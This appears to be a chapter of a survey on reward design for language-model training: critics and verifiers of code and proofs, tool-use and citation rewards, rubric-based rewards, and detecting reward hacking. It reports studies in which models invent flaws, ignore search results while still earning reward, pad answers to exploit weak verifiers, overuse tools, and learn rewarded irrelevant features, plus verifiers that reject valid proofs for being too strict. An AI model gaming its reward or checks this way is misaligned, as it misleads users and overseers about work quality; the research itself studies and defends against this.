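Suppose one critique highlights two passages and scores 1.2, another highlights five and scores 0.7, and each highlight adds a bonus of m. With m = 0.1, the first critique wins by 1.4 to 1.2. With m = 0.2, the second wins by 1.7 to 1.6. The bonus is a small reward for volume, but it is used only to choose among finished critiques. The critic never trains on it, so it can't learn to pad its critiques in response.

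Raising m made the critiques more comprehensive but also added more spurious claims. In general, critics that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, although CriticGPT invented bugs and nitpicked far more often than people did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance between catching real bugs and avoiding invented ones would produce the best training data.

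They also tried an early critic on hard competition problems, where a test suite had shown which of two solutions was right. Seeing the critiques did not significantly help contractors choose the right one. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find ones that passed, and they suspect a single critique was too little effort to expose the bugs in the ones that failed.

### The cost of a false alarm

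OpenAI's later code reviewer, part of its coding agent Codex, gives up some recall for fewer false alarms (reported faults that don't exist). Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, weigh the benefit of a comment against its costs. In their formula, a comment is worth making when

pS − V − (1 − p)F > 0, that is, when p > (V + F)/(S + F).

Here p is the chance that the comment is correct, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the effort of checking it, and F is the further damage done by a false alarm. If a correct comment saves ten hours, checking takes one hour and a false alarm wastes another two, the threshold is 25%. If a correct comment saves only two hours, the threshold is 75%. When V = 0, the threshold is the same as for any answer with a penalty for being wrong. Checking raises the threshold because the reader has to check true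 comments as well as false ones.

Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is only a rough guide to precision, since an author can ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from a checker used as a training reward, because their priority there is catching mistakes. But they warn that a model trained against such a checker may learn to write overly cautious code.

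Studies from 2026 show how much precision can fall when a system finds more faults. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares its own review system with general coding agents on a set of known issues. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 23% to 29% of the issues when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Qwen3.7-Max, but only 7% to 8% of its comments matched a known issue. The paper's own system found 12% to 20% of the issues, and 25% to 38% of its comments matched one.

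Suppose there are 100 known issues. With 26% recall and 7.5% precision, an agent finds 26 of them and makes about 320 comments that match none of them. With 16% recall and 30% precision, it finds 16 and makes about 37 such comments. A developer who wants the ten extra issues has to read about 280 more unmatched comments.

How often models find real faults and invent false ones depends heavily on the test. When seven models reviewed code in *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), 46% to 63% of the faults each reported were real (precision), and each found 34% to 63% of the real faults (recall). In *SWE-PRBench* (2026), the share of invented comments ranged from 19% for GPT-4o to 42% for a Llama model, and some of the models that detected more faults also invented more.

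Some apparent false alarms point to real faults. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which studies models reviewing each other's work, counts correct comments about pre-existing defects as false. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), two AI reviewers said that Java 25, not Java 21, was the latest version with long-term support, and the paper classes this claim as fabrication. But Java 25 has been a long-term support release since September 2025, so the claim is wrong only if judged by an earlier date.

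Readers also can't easily tell real faults from invented ones by the severity a reviewing model assigns. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, the reviewing models labeled 70% of their correct findings "major" or "critical", but also 55% of their false alarms.

### A right grade with invented reasons

In mathematics, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one model to grade proofs written in ordinary prose and another to write them. (A different Shao led the work on random rewards.) Experts first graded a sample of proofs:

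- 1 for a complete and rigorous proof
- 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or omissions
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or gap

The verifier read a proof, listed its flaws and gave a grade. If its report had the right format, its reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and an expert's.

This reward depends only on the grade, so listing more faults doesn't increase it. But the verifier could give a flawed proof the right low grade, justify it with flaws that didn't exist and still earn the full reward.

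Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with a second model, the meta-verifier, which they trained on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports. The meta-verifier checks whether the listed flaws exist and whether they justify the grade. Its instructions give 0 if every listed flaw is invented and 0.5 if only some are. A report can earn 1 if all its flaws are real or if it lists none. The verifier's reward is then the product of the two scores. For a proof with a fatal error, which an expert graded 0, the possible rewards include:

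| Verifier's report | Its grade | Score for the grade | Score for the flaws | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fatal error | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An invented flaw | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The fatal error and an invented flaw | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| No flaws | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under the original reward, the first three reports would all have earned 1. With the meta-verifier, adding an invented flaw to a correct report halves the reward, and adding a second real flaw doesn't increase it. The verifier therefore earns the most by listing only high-confidence flaws, the opposite of what a checked count encourages.

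The meta-verifier does not penalize missed flaws. Its instructions tell it to accept a report that finds no errors even if the proof has obvious ones. In the table, only the expert's grade stops the verifier from approving everything.

The average score for the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on proofs held back from training, while the grades stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier gave those scores, and training had rewarded the verifier for getting high scores from the same meta-verifier. Some of the increase could come from exploiting the meta-verifier's mistakes, so ratings by independent experts would be better evidence.

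### Paying a proof writer to admit mistakes

Shao and colleagues then used the verifier to train the proof writer. When they asked the writer to assess its own proof, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore had it write a self-assessment after each proof, in the same form as the verifier's reports, and set its reward at

0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-grade × score for the flaws it lists.

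The verifier grades the proof and checks the writer's self-assessment. A perfect proof with a matching self-assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0 if the writer rates it perfect, and 0.24 if the writer rates it 0 and identifies real flaws.

Suppose a proof is either perfect, with probability p, or worthless. Claiming that it is perfect earns p on average. Calling it worthless earns 0.76p + 0.24(1 − p), if the writer can name the real flaws whenever there are any. Claiming that it is perfect earns more when p is above 50%, the same threshold as with a penalty of 1. Changing the weight of 0.24 would change the reward for honesty but not the threshold.

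The reward for honesty actually rewards agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses a fatal error and gives the proof full marks, a writer that reports the error and grades its own proof 0 receives 0.76 instead of 1.

In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced all human grading with automated grading. They generated many reports on each proof and had the meta-verifier assess every report of a flaw several times. A proof received the lowest grade that enough confirmed reports supported, or full marks if no reported flaw was confirmed. With up to 64 checks of each proof, the final system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition, as graded by experts. This shows that the whole system could write correct proofs, but not how much the meta-verifier contributed.

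### Proof graders in 2026

Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, tested that contribution more directly. They first collected 888 proofs by AI models, had experts mark the errors, and measured how often leading models accepted the valid proofs and rejected the invalid ones. In the last column, a rejection counts only if the reasons also agree with the experts' analysis:

| Model | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Rejected for sound reasons |
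|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

Checking the reasons lowered the rejection rate by an average of 12.3 points across all 11 models. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict. It often treated customary omissions and harmless notation choices as errors.

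Kong and colleagues then trained a smaller verifier and added one measure at a time. These results come from 94 proofs held back from training:

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 65.5% | 67.3% |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% |
| With more expert-graded proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% |
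| With repaired, valid proofs added | 81.4% | 77.0% |
| Accepting only if eight checks agree | 79.4% | 85.0% |

Rewarding the verifier for sound reasons raised the rejection rate by 4.8 points, or fewer than five proofs. The training data mattered more, because most of the expert-graded proofs were invalid and the verifier learned to reject too readily. Adding valid proofs corrected this. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, the model that checked the reasons also had the experts' analysis to compare them with.

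Another approach scores the critic on whether its criticism improves or worsens an answer. In *ReCrit* (2026), a model answers a scientific question and then reconsiders. It gets 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and −1 for replacing a right answer with a wrong one. It gets 0.6 for leaving a right answer alone and −0.1 for leaving a wrong one uncorrected. Correcting a wrong answer therefore scores 1.1 points more than leaving it, while spoiling a right one scores 1.6 points less. Even if the model could fix every wrong answer, it should change an answer only when it is more than 59% sure that the answer is wrong. This method penalizes harmful false alarms without anyone checking each criticism, but it needs an answer key.

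### Does every checker need another checker?

DeepSeek's verifier could invent flaws, so it needed a meta-verifier to check it. The meta-verifier is also a model that can be wrong, so it seems to need its own checker, and so on without end.

Shao and colleagues reply that confirming a stated flaw is easier than finding one. Showing that 8,051 isn't prime may require trying many divisors, but anyone told that it equals 83 × 97 can confirm this with one multiplication. Similarly, a critic may have to search a whole proof for the step that fails, while its checker can concentrate on the step the critic names. Checking gets easier the more precisely the critic states the fault. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), which applies the method to images, reports better results when the critic draws a box around the fault than when it explains the fault in words.

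The reply works only for flaws that someone has stated. A report of "no flaws" gives the second checker nothing to confirm. The usual answer is to search several times, but each search is another opportunity for a false alarm. Suppose one pass finds a real flaw in 30% of invalid proofs and invents one in 10% of valid proofs, and errors are independent. A confirmation step then keeps 90% of the real flaws and discards 90% of the invented ones:

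| | One pass | Eight passes | Eight passes with confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid proofs rejected | 30% | 94% | 92% |
| Valid proofs rejected | 10% | 57% | 8% |

Confirmation therefore doesn't have to be perfect to make repeated searching useful. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that an agent with a confirmation step caught the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs and passed 8 of 11 valid ones, whereas simpler graders invented gaps in valid proofs. The sample is tiny, but the method addressed both missed flaws and invented ones. In code review, *HalluJudge* (2026) detected invented comments with a precision and recall of 0.85.

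Real errors are not independent, however. In the experiment by Kong and colleagues, requiring eight checks to agree cut the acceptance of valid proofs only from 81% to 79%. Independent errors would have cut it to about 19%, so the checks must mostly have made the same mistakes on the same proofs. More checks by the same model will not find a flaw that it consistently overlooks. A different model may find the flaw but can add its own mistakes. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, some reviewers wrongly claimed that features or tools used by the other model did not exist.

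There is only weak evidence that checking keeps getting easier with each added level of critique. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had people answer exam questions, critique pairs of answers, and then critique pairs of critiques. On high school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. But each later judgment drew on more people's work. Critiques of critiques were only 0 to 4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among critiques that took the same total effort, a difference of fewer than three of the 64 questions in each of the five tasks.

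AI models mostly showed no such improvement in the same study. When both original answers were wrong, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave the right one only about 1% of the time. Those models are now old, and Wen and colleagues asked them to give the right answer, which is harder than confirming a stated flaw.

Some faults can be confirmed without relying on anyone's opinion. A critic can support a claimed bug with an input that makes the program fail, which anyone can run, and a formal proof checker can settle whether a proof is correct if someone translates it into a formal language. Otherwise the final judgment falls to experts, who don't always agree. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted errors into correct olympiad solutions and had two experts grade the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58%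 of the time and were within a point of each other 85% of the time. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

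## Tool calls, citations and checklist items as rewards (2025 to 2026)

An agent that searches the web can reach the right answer without using what it found, just as DeepSeek's proof verifier could give the right grade for invented reasons. A program can count an agent's searches and citations and check that each one is valid, but it can't easily tell whether any of them affected the answer. Similarly, when rewards are based on a checklist, a judge can confirm that an answer contains the listed items, but the reward may give little weight to the rest of the answer.

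### Searches that don't affect the answer

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, studied research agents, which answer questions by searching several times. In each round, the agent reasons about the question, calls a tool such as web search, and reads the results. Developers usually train such agents with the reward

λ × format score + (1 − λ) × answer score.

The format score depends on whether the tool calls are well formed, the answer score depends on whether the final answer is right, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither score depends on how the agent uses the search results. An agent that can name the author of *Hamlet* without searching can run a valid search, ignore the results, answer correctly and get the full reward.

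Ma and colleagues call it tool-call hacking when an agent earns a high reward although its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. They look for agents that keep calling the same tool whatever the question, or whose reasoning and answer stay the same when someone changes the search results. They apply the term only to tools that retrieve information, because mistakes with a calculator or a program are usually visible in the result.

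They retrained an earlier agent, DeepResearcher, with an extra tool and this standard reward. The retrained agent made 94.6% of its calls to web search, which returns only titles and short snippets, and 3.2% to the browser, which reads whole pages. It also scored lower than the original agent on five of seven sets of questions. However, a strong preference for one tool doesn't prove that the agent ignored the results.

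A more direct test replaced the text of the search results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher carried on as if it had found the information it was searching for. Ma and colleagues describe this behavior as consistent, but they give only one example and don't report how often it happened.

### Changing the evidence to see whether the agent notices

Ma and colleagues propose a training method called Proof-of-Use, which gives every retrieved passage an identification number. After each search, the agent must say whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the passages that helped. A step earns 1 point if the declaration has the right form and every cited passage exists, and −1 otherwise. The agent's reward is the average over its steps, so it gains nothing by adding citations. But an agent could earn the maximum score by declaring every search helpful and citing the first result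 each time.

The method therefore also tests whether the declaration depends on the evidence. Let q be the probability that the model gives to "helpful" after reading the real results. If the agent declared them helpful, a program replaces the cited passages with text on an unrelated topic and measures the new probability, q′. The agent earns q − q′. If its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.2, it earns 0.7, but if its probability falls only to 0.88 because it would have said "helpful" regardless, it earns 0.02.

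If the agent said the results were unhelpful, the program replaces one of them with a relevant-looking passage written by another model, and the agent earns q′ − q. The new passage need not be true, so this part of the test rewards the agent for noticing relevant text but not for doubting it.

Both parts test the agent's verdict on the evidence, not its final answer, so an agent could judge each search carefully and then answer from memory. To reduce this risk, a judge model scores how well the cited passages support the final answer. This score counts for most of the answer reward early in training. As the agent becomes more accurate, a formula shifts the weight to whether the answer is right.

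Ma and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters in this way. An AI judge scored it 4 to 11 percentage points higher than DeepResearcher with the same tools on all seven sets of questions. On a simpler measure, word overlap with the correct answer, it also scored higher on all seven, though by less than two points on two of them. The model had first learned the procedure from examples written by GPT-5, which may have helped. Those examples weren't enough by themselves, since on one set the judge accepted 45.5% of the model's answers before reinforcement learning and 67.2% afterwards.

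The agent was also less affected by irrelevant tools. When Ma and colleagues added a useless tool in a test of biomedical questions, DeepResearcher's score fell from 38.9 to 31.8, while their agent's fell from 45.6 to 43.9. Changing the evidence twice per attempt instead of once made training steadier and improved the final result. Without the score for supporting evidence, training often collapsed. These results suggest that the new rewards taught the agent to use evidence better, but they don't measure how often it still ran searches without using the results.

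### Rewarding each turn of a long task

Search agents finish within a few steps, but agents that edit files or video may take dozens of turns before anyone can judge the result. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, studied whether scoring each turn helps such an agent learn. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. In the simplest task, Content Selection, the agent chose which shots to use. In the longest, Fine Cut, it added sound and transitions to a rough edit. Two other tasks involved ordering and trimming the shots.

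The outcome reward scored the finished work, partly by comparing it with the film's real trailer. The process reward came from a different AI judge, which scored each turn. The researchers gave the process reward a fixed weight of 0.5 in one run. In another, they kept that weight for the first 20 updates, reduced it to zero over the next ten, and then trained on the outcome alone. Scores run from 0 to 1:

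| Training | Content Selection | Fine Cut | All four tasks | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process reward | 0.482 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Process reward faded out | 0.804 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 100 | 6.2% |

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent reasoned at length, called tools repeatedly, and often used up its allowance before submitting a result. Its Content Selection score was barely higher than 0.478, the score it would have received for submitting every shot.

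The policies in the experiments on reasoning steps collected a sum of points, but this agent's training compared each turn with the same turn in other attempts, so extra turns did not automatically earn more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judge rewarded useful habits, such as looking at the footage and checking earlier work, and that the agent then overused them. Another look at the footage can seem reasonable on its own even when the agent has already seen enough.

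The process reward did help on Fine Cut, where even the fixed weight beat training on the outcome alone. An outcome reward gives every turn of an attempt the same credit, which works poorly when an attempt mixes good and bad turns. The judge rated 36% of the untrained model's turns on Fine Cut as bad and only 17% as good. On the other three tasks, it rated 9% to 12% as bad and at least 43% as good, and scoring each turn helped much less.

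Fading out the process reward kept most of the early benefit. But the researchers chose when to fade it after seeing the outcome reward fall in the run that kept the process reward's weight fixed. A developer who had only the process reward would have seen it rising and had no reason to fade it out.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

For open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, developers often have no single correct outcome to compare an answer with. Instead, they write a rubric for each question and have a model decide whether the answer meets each criterion. Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something desirable and negative for something undesirable. Let g be 1 if the verifier decides that the criterion describes the answer, and 0 if not. The reward is then

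R = (sum of w·g over desirable criteria + sum of |w|·(1 − g) over undesirable ones) / sum of all |w|.

An answer therefore earns points for containing what it should and for avoiding what it shouldn't.

Suppose a question asks how to take a painkiller safely. The rubric gives 5 points for stating the maximum daily dose, 3 for listing side effects and 2 for advising the reader to ask a pharmacist. One answer correctly states the dose and nothing else. Another meets all three criteria but also includes a false statement. Which one scores higher depends on whether the rubric mentions false statements:

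| Weight of "contains a false statement" | Short, true answer | Long answer with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the rubric | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| −10 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Without the negative criterion, the rubric is a checked count, so the false statement costs nothing.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes another common version of the formula, which subtracts penalties from the positive points, divides by the highest possible positive total, and sets negative scores to zero. Once an answer has reached zero, further faults don't lower its score. The paper also notes that easy criteria can make up for a missed critical one. In the example, an answer that leaves out the maximum dose but meets the other two criteria scores 0.50, the same as one that gives only the maximum dose.

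### When the verifier gives credit too easily

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI tested what such rewards teach a model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from an existing collection. In each subject, they trained the model once with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which was more accurate but cost much more to run.

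To find out how much of the reward was deserved, they had three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) grade the same answers against the same rubrics. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority of this panel on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

The researchers compared versions of the policy saved 25 updates apart and identified the criteria that the verifier credited only in the later version. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected. If the verifier newly credits criteria worth 100 points and all three judges reject the same 39 points' worth, the rate is 39%. A single dissenting judge keeps a credit from counting as exploitation, so the researchers regard the rate as a lower bound.

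| Subject | Verifier in training | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15% to 21% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 19% to 28% |

By the end, the panel judged most of what GPT-4o-mini newly credited to be wrong. Larger policies had the same problem. In medicine, with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, models with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39%, and their rates rose by about 25 points.

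A rising exploitation rate doesn't by itself prove that a policy is gaming the verifier more. Suppose random mistakes by the verifier add 40 points of false credit every 25 updates. If real progress adds 60 points early in training and only 20 later, the rate rises from 40% to 67% even though false credit stays the same. But random mistakes also remove credit, so they wouldn't keep raising the total. GPT-4o-mini's reward rose sharply, while the panel's reward in medicine rose from 0.25 to a peak of 0.38 and ended at 0.36.

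HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, gave a similar result. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.316.

The false credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, for example by naming two symptoms when the criterion asked for three. In 35%, the verifier credited something that the answer only implied or left unsupported. In 29%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same.

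The panel can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with human experts on answers to 200 other questions. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, and GPT-4o-mini agreed less. So some of the credits that GPT-OSS-120B gave and the panel rejected may have been deserved.

The researchers also found a way to tell when training has stopped helping without using a panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. The answers written with the rubric were good. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained model's answers 0.75, about twice the trained model's peak score without the rubric. A rise in this likelihood therefore suggests that the policy is learning to write such answers without the rubric. In all four runs, the likelihood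 peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so it could not be used to decide when to stop.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A perfect verifier would apply the rubric correctly, but the rubric might still reward the wrong things. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with the original model on 500 questions. Panel judges who used the rubrics preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. (The paper's table of results, which leaves out ties, gives 86.3% and 82.2%.)

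The judges without rubrics also rated particular qualities on a scale of 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, and the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Training with the weaker verifier lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. In the matching comparisons, training with the stronger verifier lowered it by 0.95 and 0.31 points.

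Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to the content of the rubrics. A model sorted 12,956 criteria by type, and 90.2% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a specific fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% went to things it should avoid, including 3.6% for checking that its statements were true. During training, the share of "contain" criteria that the trained model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

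A single criterion for truth does little to deter false statements. Suppose a rubric gives 4 points to an answer with no false statements and 3 points for each required fact. A new sentence has a 20% chance of supplying a required fact and a 10% chance of being false. If the answer contains no errors yet, adding the sentence gains 0.6 points and loses 0.4 on average, so it raises the expected score. After the first false statement, further ones don't lower the score. The policy then maximizes its expected score by adding every sentence that might match a criterion.

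The fall in factual correctness depends partly on the scoring method. Judges were told to score answers by the number of false claims, giving 5 for one or two, 3 for three or four, and 1 for five or more. An answer nearly three times as long will therefore score lower even if its precision stays the same. When the model met more of the "contain" criteria for a question, its answer tended to include more false claims, but they didn't make up a larger share of its claims. Having more false claims is still worse for a patient who can't tell which ones are false.

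Mahmoud and colleagues present the imbalance in the rubrics only as a plausible cause, because their evidence is correlational. As a next step, they suggest training a model with rubrics that give more weight to errors. They also ran each combination of subject and verifier only once. AI models made all the main judgments, so the judges with and without rubrics might share faults that human readers would notice.

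Their check on HealthBench also leaves the cause open. On its questions, completeness rose by 0.84 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.42 and overall quality by only 0.24. The researchers consider these smaller effects consistent with HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to things an answer should avoid. But they tested the same model, which had been trained on the unbalanced rubrics, and the judges rated its answers without rubrics, so HealthBench's rubrics can't explain the smaller loss in quality. HealthBench's questions may have invited fewer additions.

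### Adding penalties and requiring substance

The obvious remedy is to add negative criteria. According to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), an earlier method called RIFL adds a fixed set for known kinds of failure, but people have to write them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) has a model write new negative criteria during training. The model receives groups of scored answers and looks for flaws in the higher-scoring ones that make them worse for the reader. Its instructions mention padding, stacked questions, and formulaic openings and closings. The paper applies this procedure to reward models trained on preferences, but it could also add criteria to a rubric.

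A reviewer of this kind can spot a habit that recurs across many answers, but a single wrong dose in a well-written answer is harder to spot because it looks like a correct dose. A criterion such as "contains a false statement" helps only if the verifier can recognize false statements, which still requires checking claims one by one.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups some criteria so that an answer must meet all of them to earn any points for them. In the painkiller example, a developer could put all three criteria in one group. An answer that left out the maximum dose would then earn nothing for listing the side effects. Grouping stops answers from making up for missed critical criteria by meeting easy ones, but it doesn't penalize padding.

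Other methods look for faults in the verifier's decisions or in the rubric itself. *MetaRubric* (2026) found that judges sometimes gave high scores for empty assurances or general safety advice when the required content was missing. Its test deletes the relevant content from an answer and checks whether the judge still awards the points. The test in Proof-of-Use is similar, but it changes what the agent reads instead of what the judge reads. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubric before training begins, so it can't help with behavior that the policy develops later.

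### Changing the rubric during training

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the rubric unchanged but scores only a random selection of its criteria at each step. If all the criteria have equal weight, the average reward for an answer stays the same, so the method can't correct a rubric whose criteria mostly reward content. Any benefit has to come from making the reward less predictable.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a single criterion for writing fiction. Its score on that criterion kept rising, but the overall quality of its stories peaked at about step 100 and then fell. Their method therefore adds a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally.

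They also replace absolute scores with comparisons. For each criterion, the original version of the model compares every pair of sampled answers, and an answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. The average reward within a group is always one half, so the policy can't raise the reward of every answer at once, as it can when a judge scores each answer separately.

The researchers tested each change on Qwen3-4B. For fiction, GPT-5.2 compared the new stories with those of the original model. For health questions, the table gives the improvement on HealthBench:

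| Rubric | Scoring | Fiction win rate | HealthBench gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Absolute | 57.5% | 8.3% |
| Fixed, random criteria left out | Absolute | 65.7% | – |
| Fixed | Comparisons | 69.6% | – |
| Growing | Absolute | 55.7% | 13.4% |
| Growing | Comparisons | 73.9% | 14.6% |

Comparing answers produced most of the gain in fiction, while the growing rubric produced most of the gain on health questions. Motwani and colleagues suggest this is because a judge can score concrete medical criteria fairly consistently without comparing answers. Leaving out criteria at random helped on this fiction test but lowered the win rate on another writing test from 61.1% to 55.4%.

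Three professional annotators also preferred the new model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. This is stronger evidence than an evaluation by another model, although the annotators did not compare the stories with those produced using a fixed rubric. Neither result shows that the method reduces false claims, because fiction doesn't have to be true and more than three quarters of HealthBench's weight goes to things an answer should contain. A model could gain on HealthBench in the same way as the one trained by Mahmoud and colleagues, by covering more points less carefully.

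### Detecting when the gaming begins

A developer who can't prevent gaming may still be able to notice it and stop training. Testing a detector requires runs in which the researchers know when the gaming began, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built a testbed called CHERRL, described in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. (A different Wang led the survey of reward hacking in large models.) They added 0.5 to an ordinary rubric score whenever an answer had a certain irrelevant feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a set format. They trained Qwen3-4B on the combined reward and tracked the rubric score and the bonus separately. They dated the start of gaming to the point where the bonus had become large and the feature was common among high-scoring answers.

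The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, but at very different times. The researchers compared this timing with an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is above 1 if the feature was more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones:

| Rewarded feature | Training questions | Odds ratio | Gaming began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for itself | Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
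| Praise for itself | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Set format | Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Particular words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Blessing | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |

The policy usually first exploited features that were already correlated with good answers, probably because training reinforced them along with the good work. This pattern comes from only six runs. If it holds more widely, a policy should quickly learn to write longer answers when a judge scores them higher, since thorough answers tend to be longer.

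The bonuses also did different amounts of damage. Training on health questions without a bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1 instead. With the bonuses for particular words and for blessings, it rose only slightly, to 44.4 and 43.2 respectively.

Wang and colleagues built an agent to find when gaming began from the training logs alone. It had access to the questions, rubrics, answers and combined scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, proposed what might have changed, and narrowed down when the change began. With its best underlying model, its estimates for the six runs were off by a total of 120 steps, compared with 198 to 420 for general coding agents. Monitors that examined the model's reasoning one step at a time missed the gaming completely in three of the six runs,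 because a single boastful answer doesn't show that boasting has become more common.

All six runs contained gaming, so this comparison can't show how often the detector would wrongly flag a run without gaming. Each run also rewarded only one simple feature. A gradual increase in plausible but false claims would be harder to detect, because the detector would have to distinguish false claims from true ones.

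## Counting the finished work of AI agents: code, bug reports and papers (2025 to 2026)

By 2025, AI agents could write a complete code change, security report or research paper, which gave companies new things to count. Companies mostly use these counts to manage employees, pay outsiders or promote a product, and none of these uses trains a model. But the counts can still encourage volume as a training reward does, because whoever runs the agent gains by submitting more. Someone also has to check the extra work, which usually takes much more effort than producing it.

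### Twice as many pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, and colleagues normally review it before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

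| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

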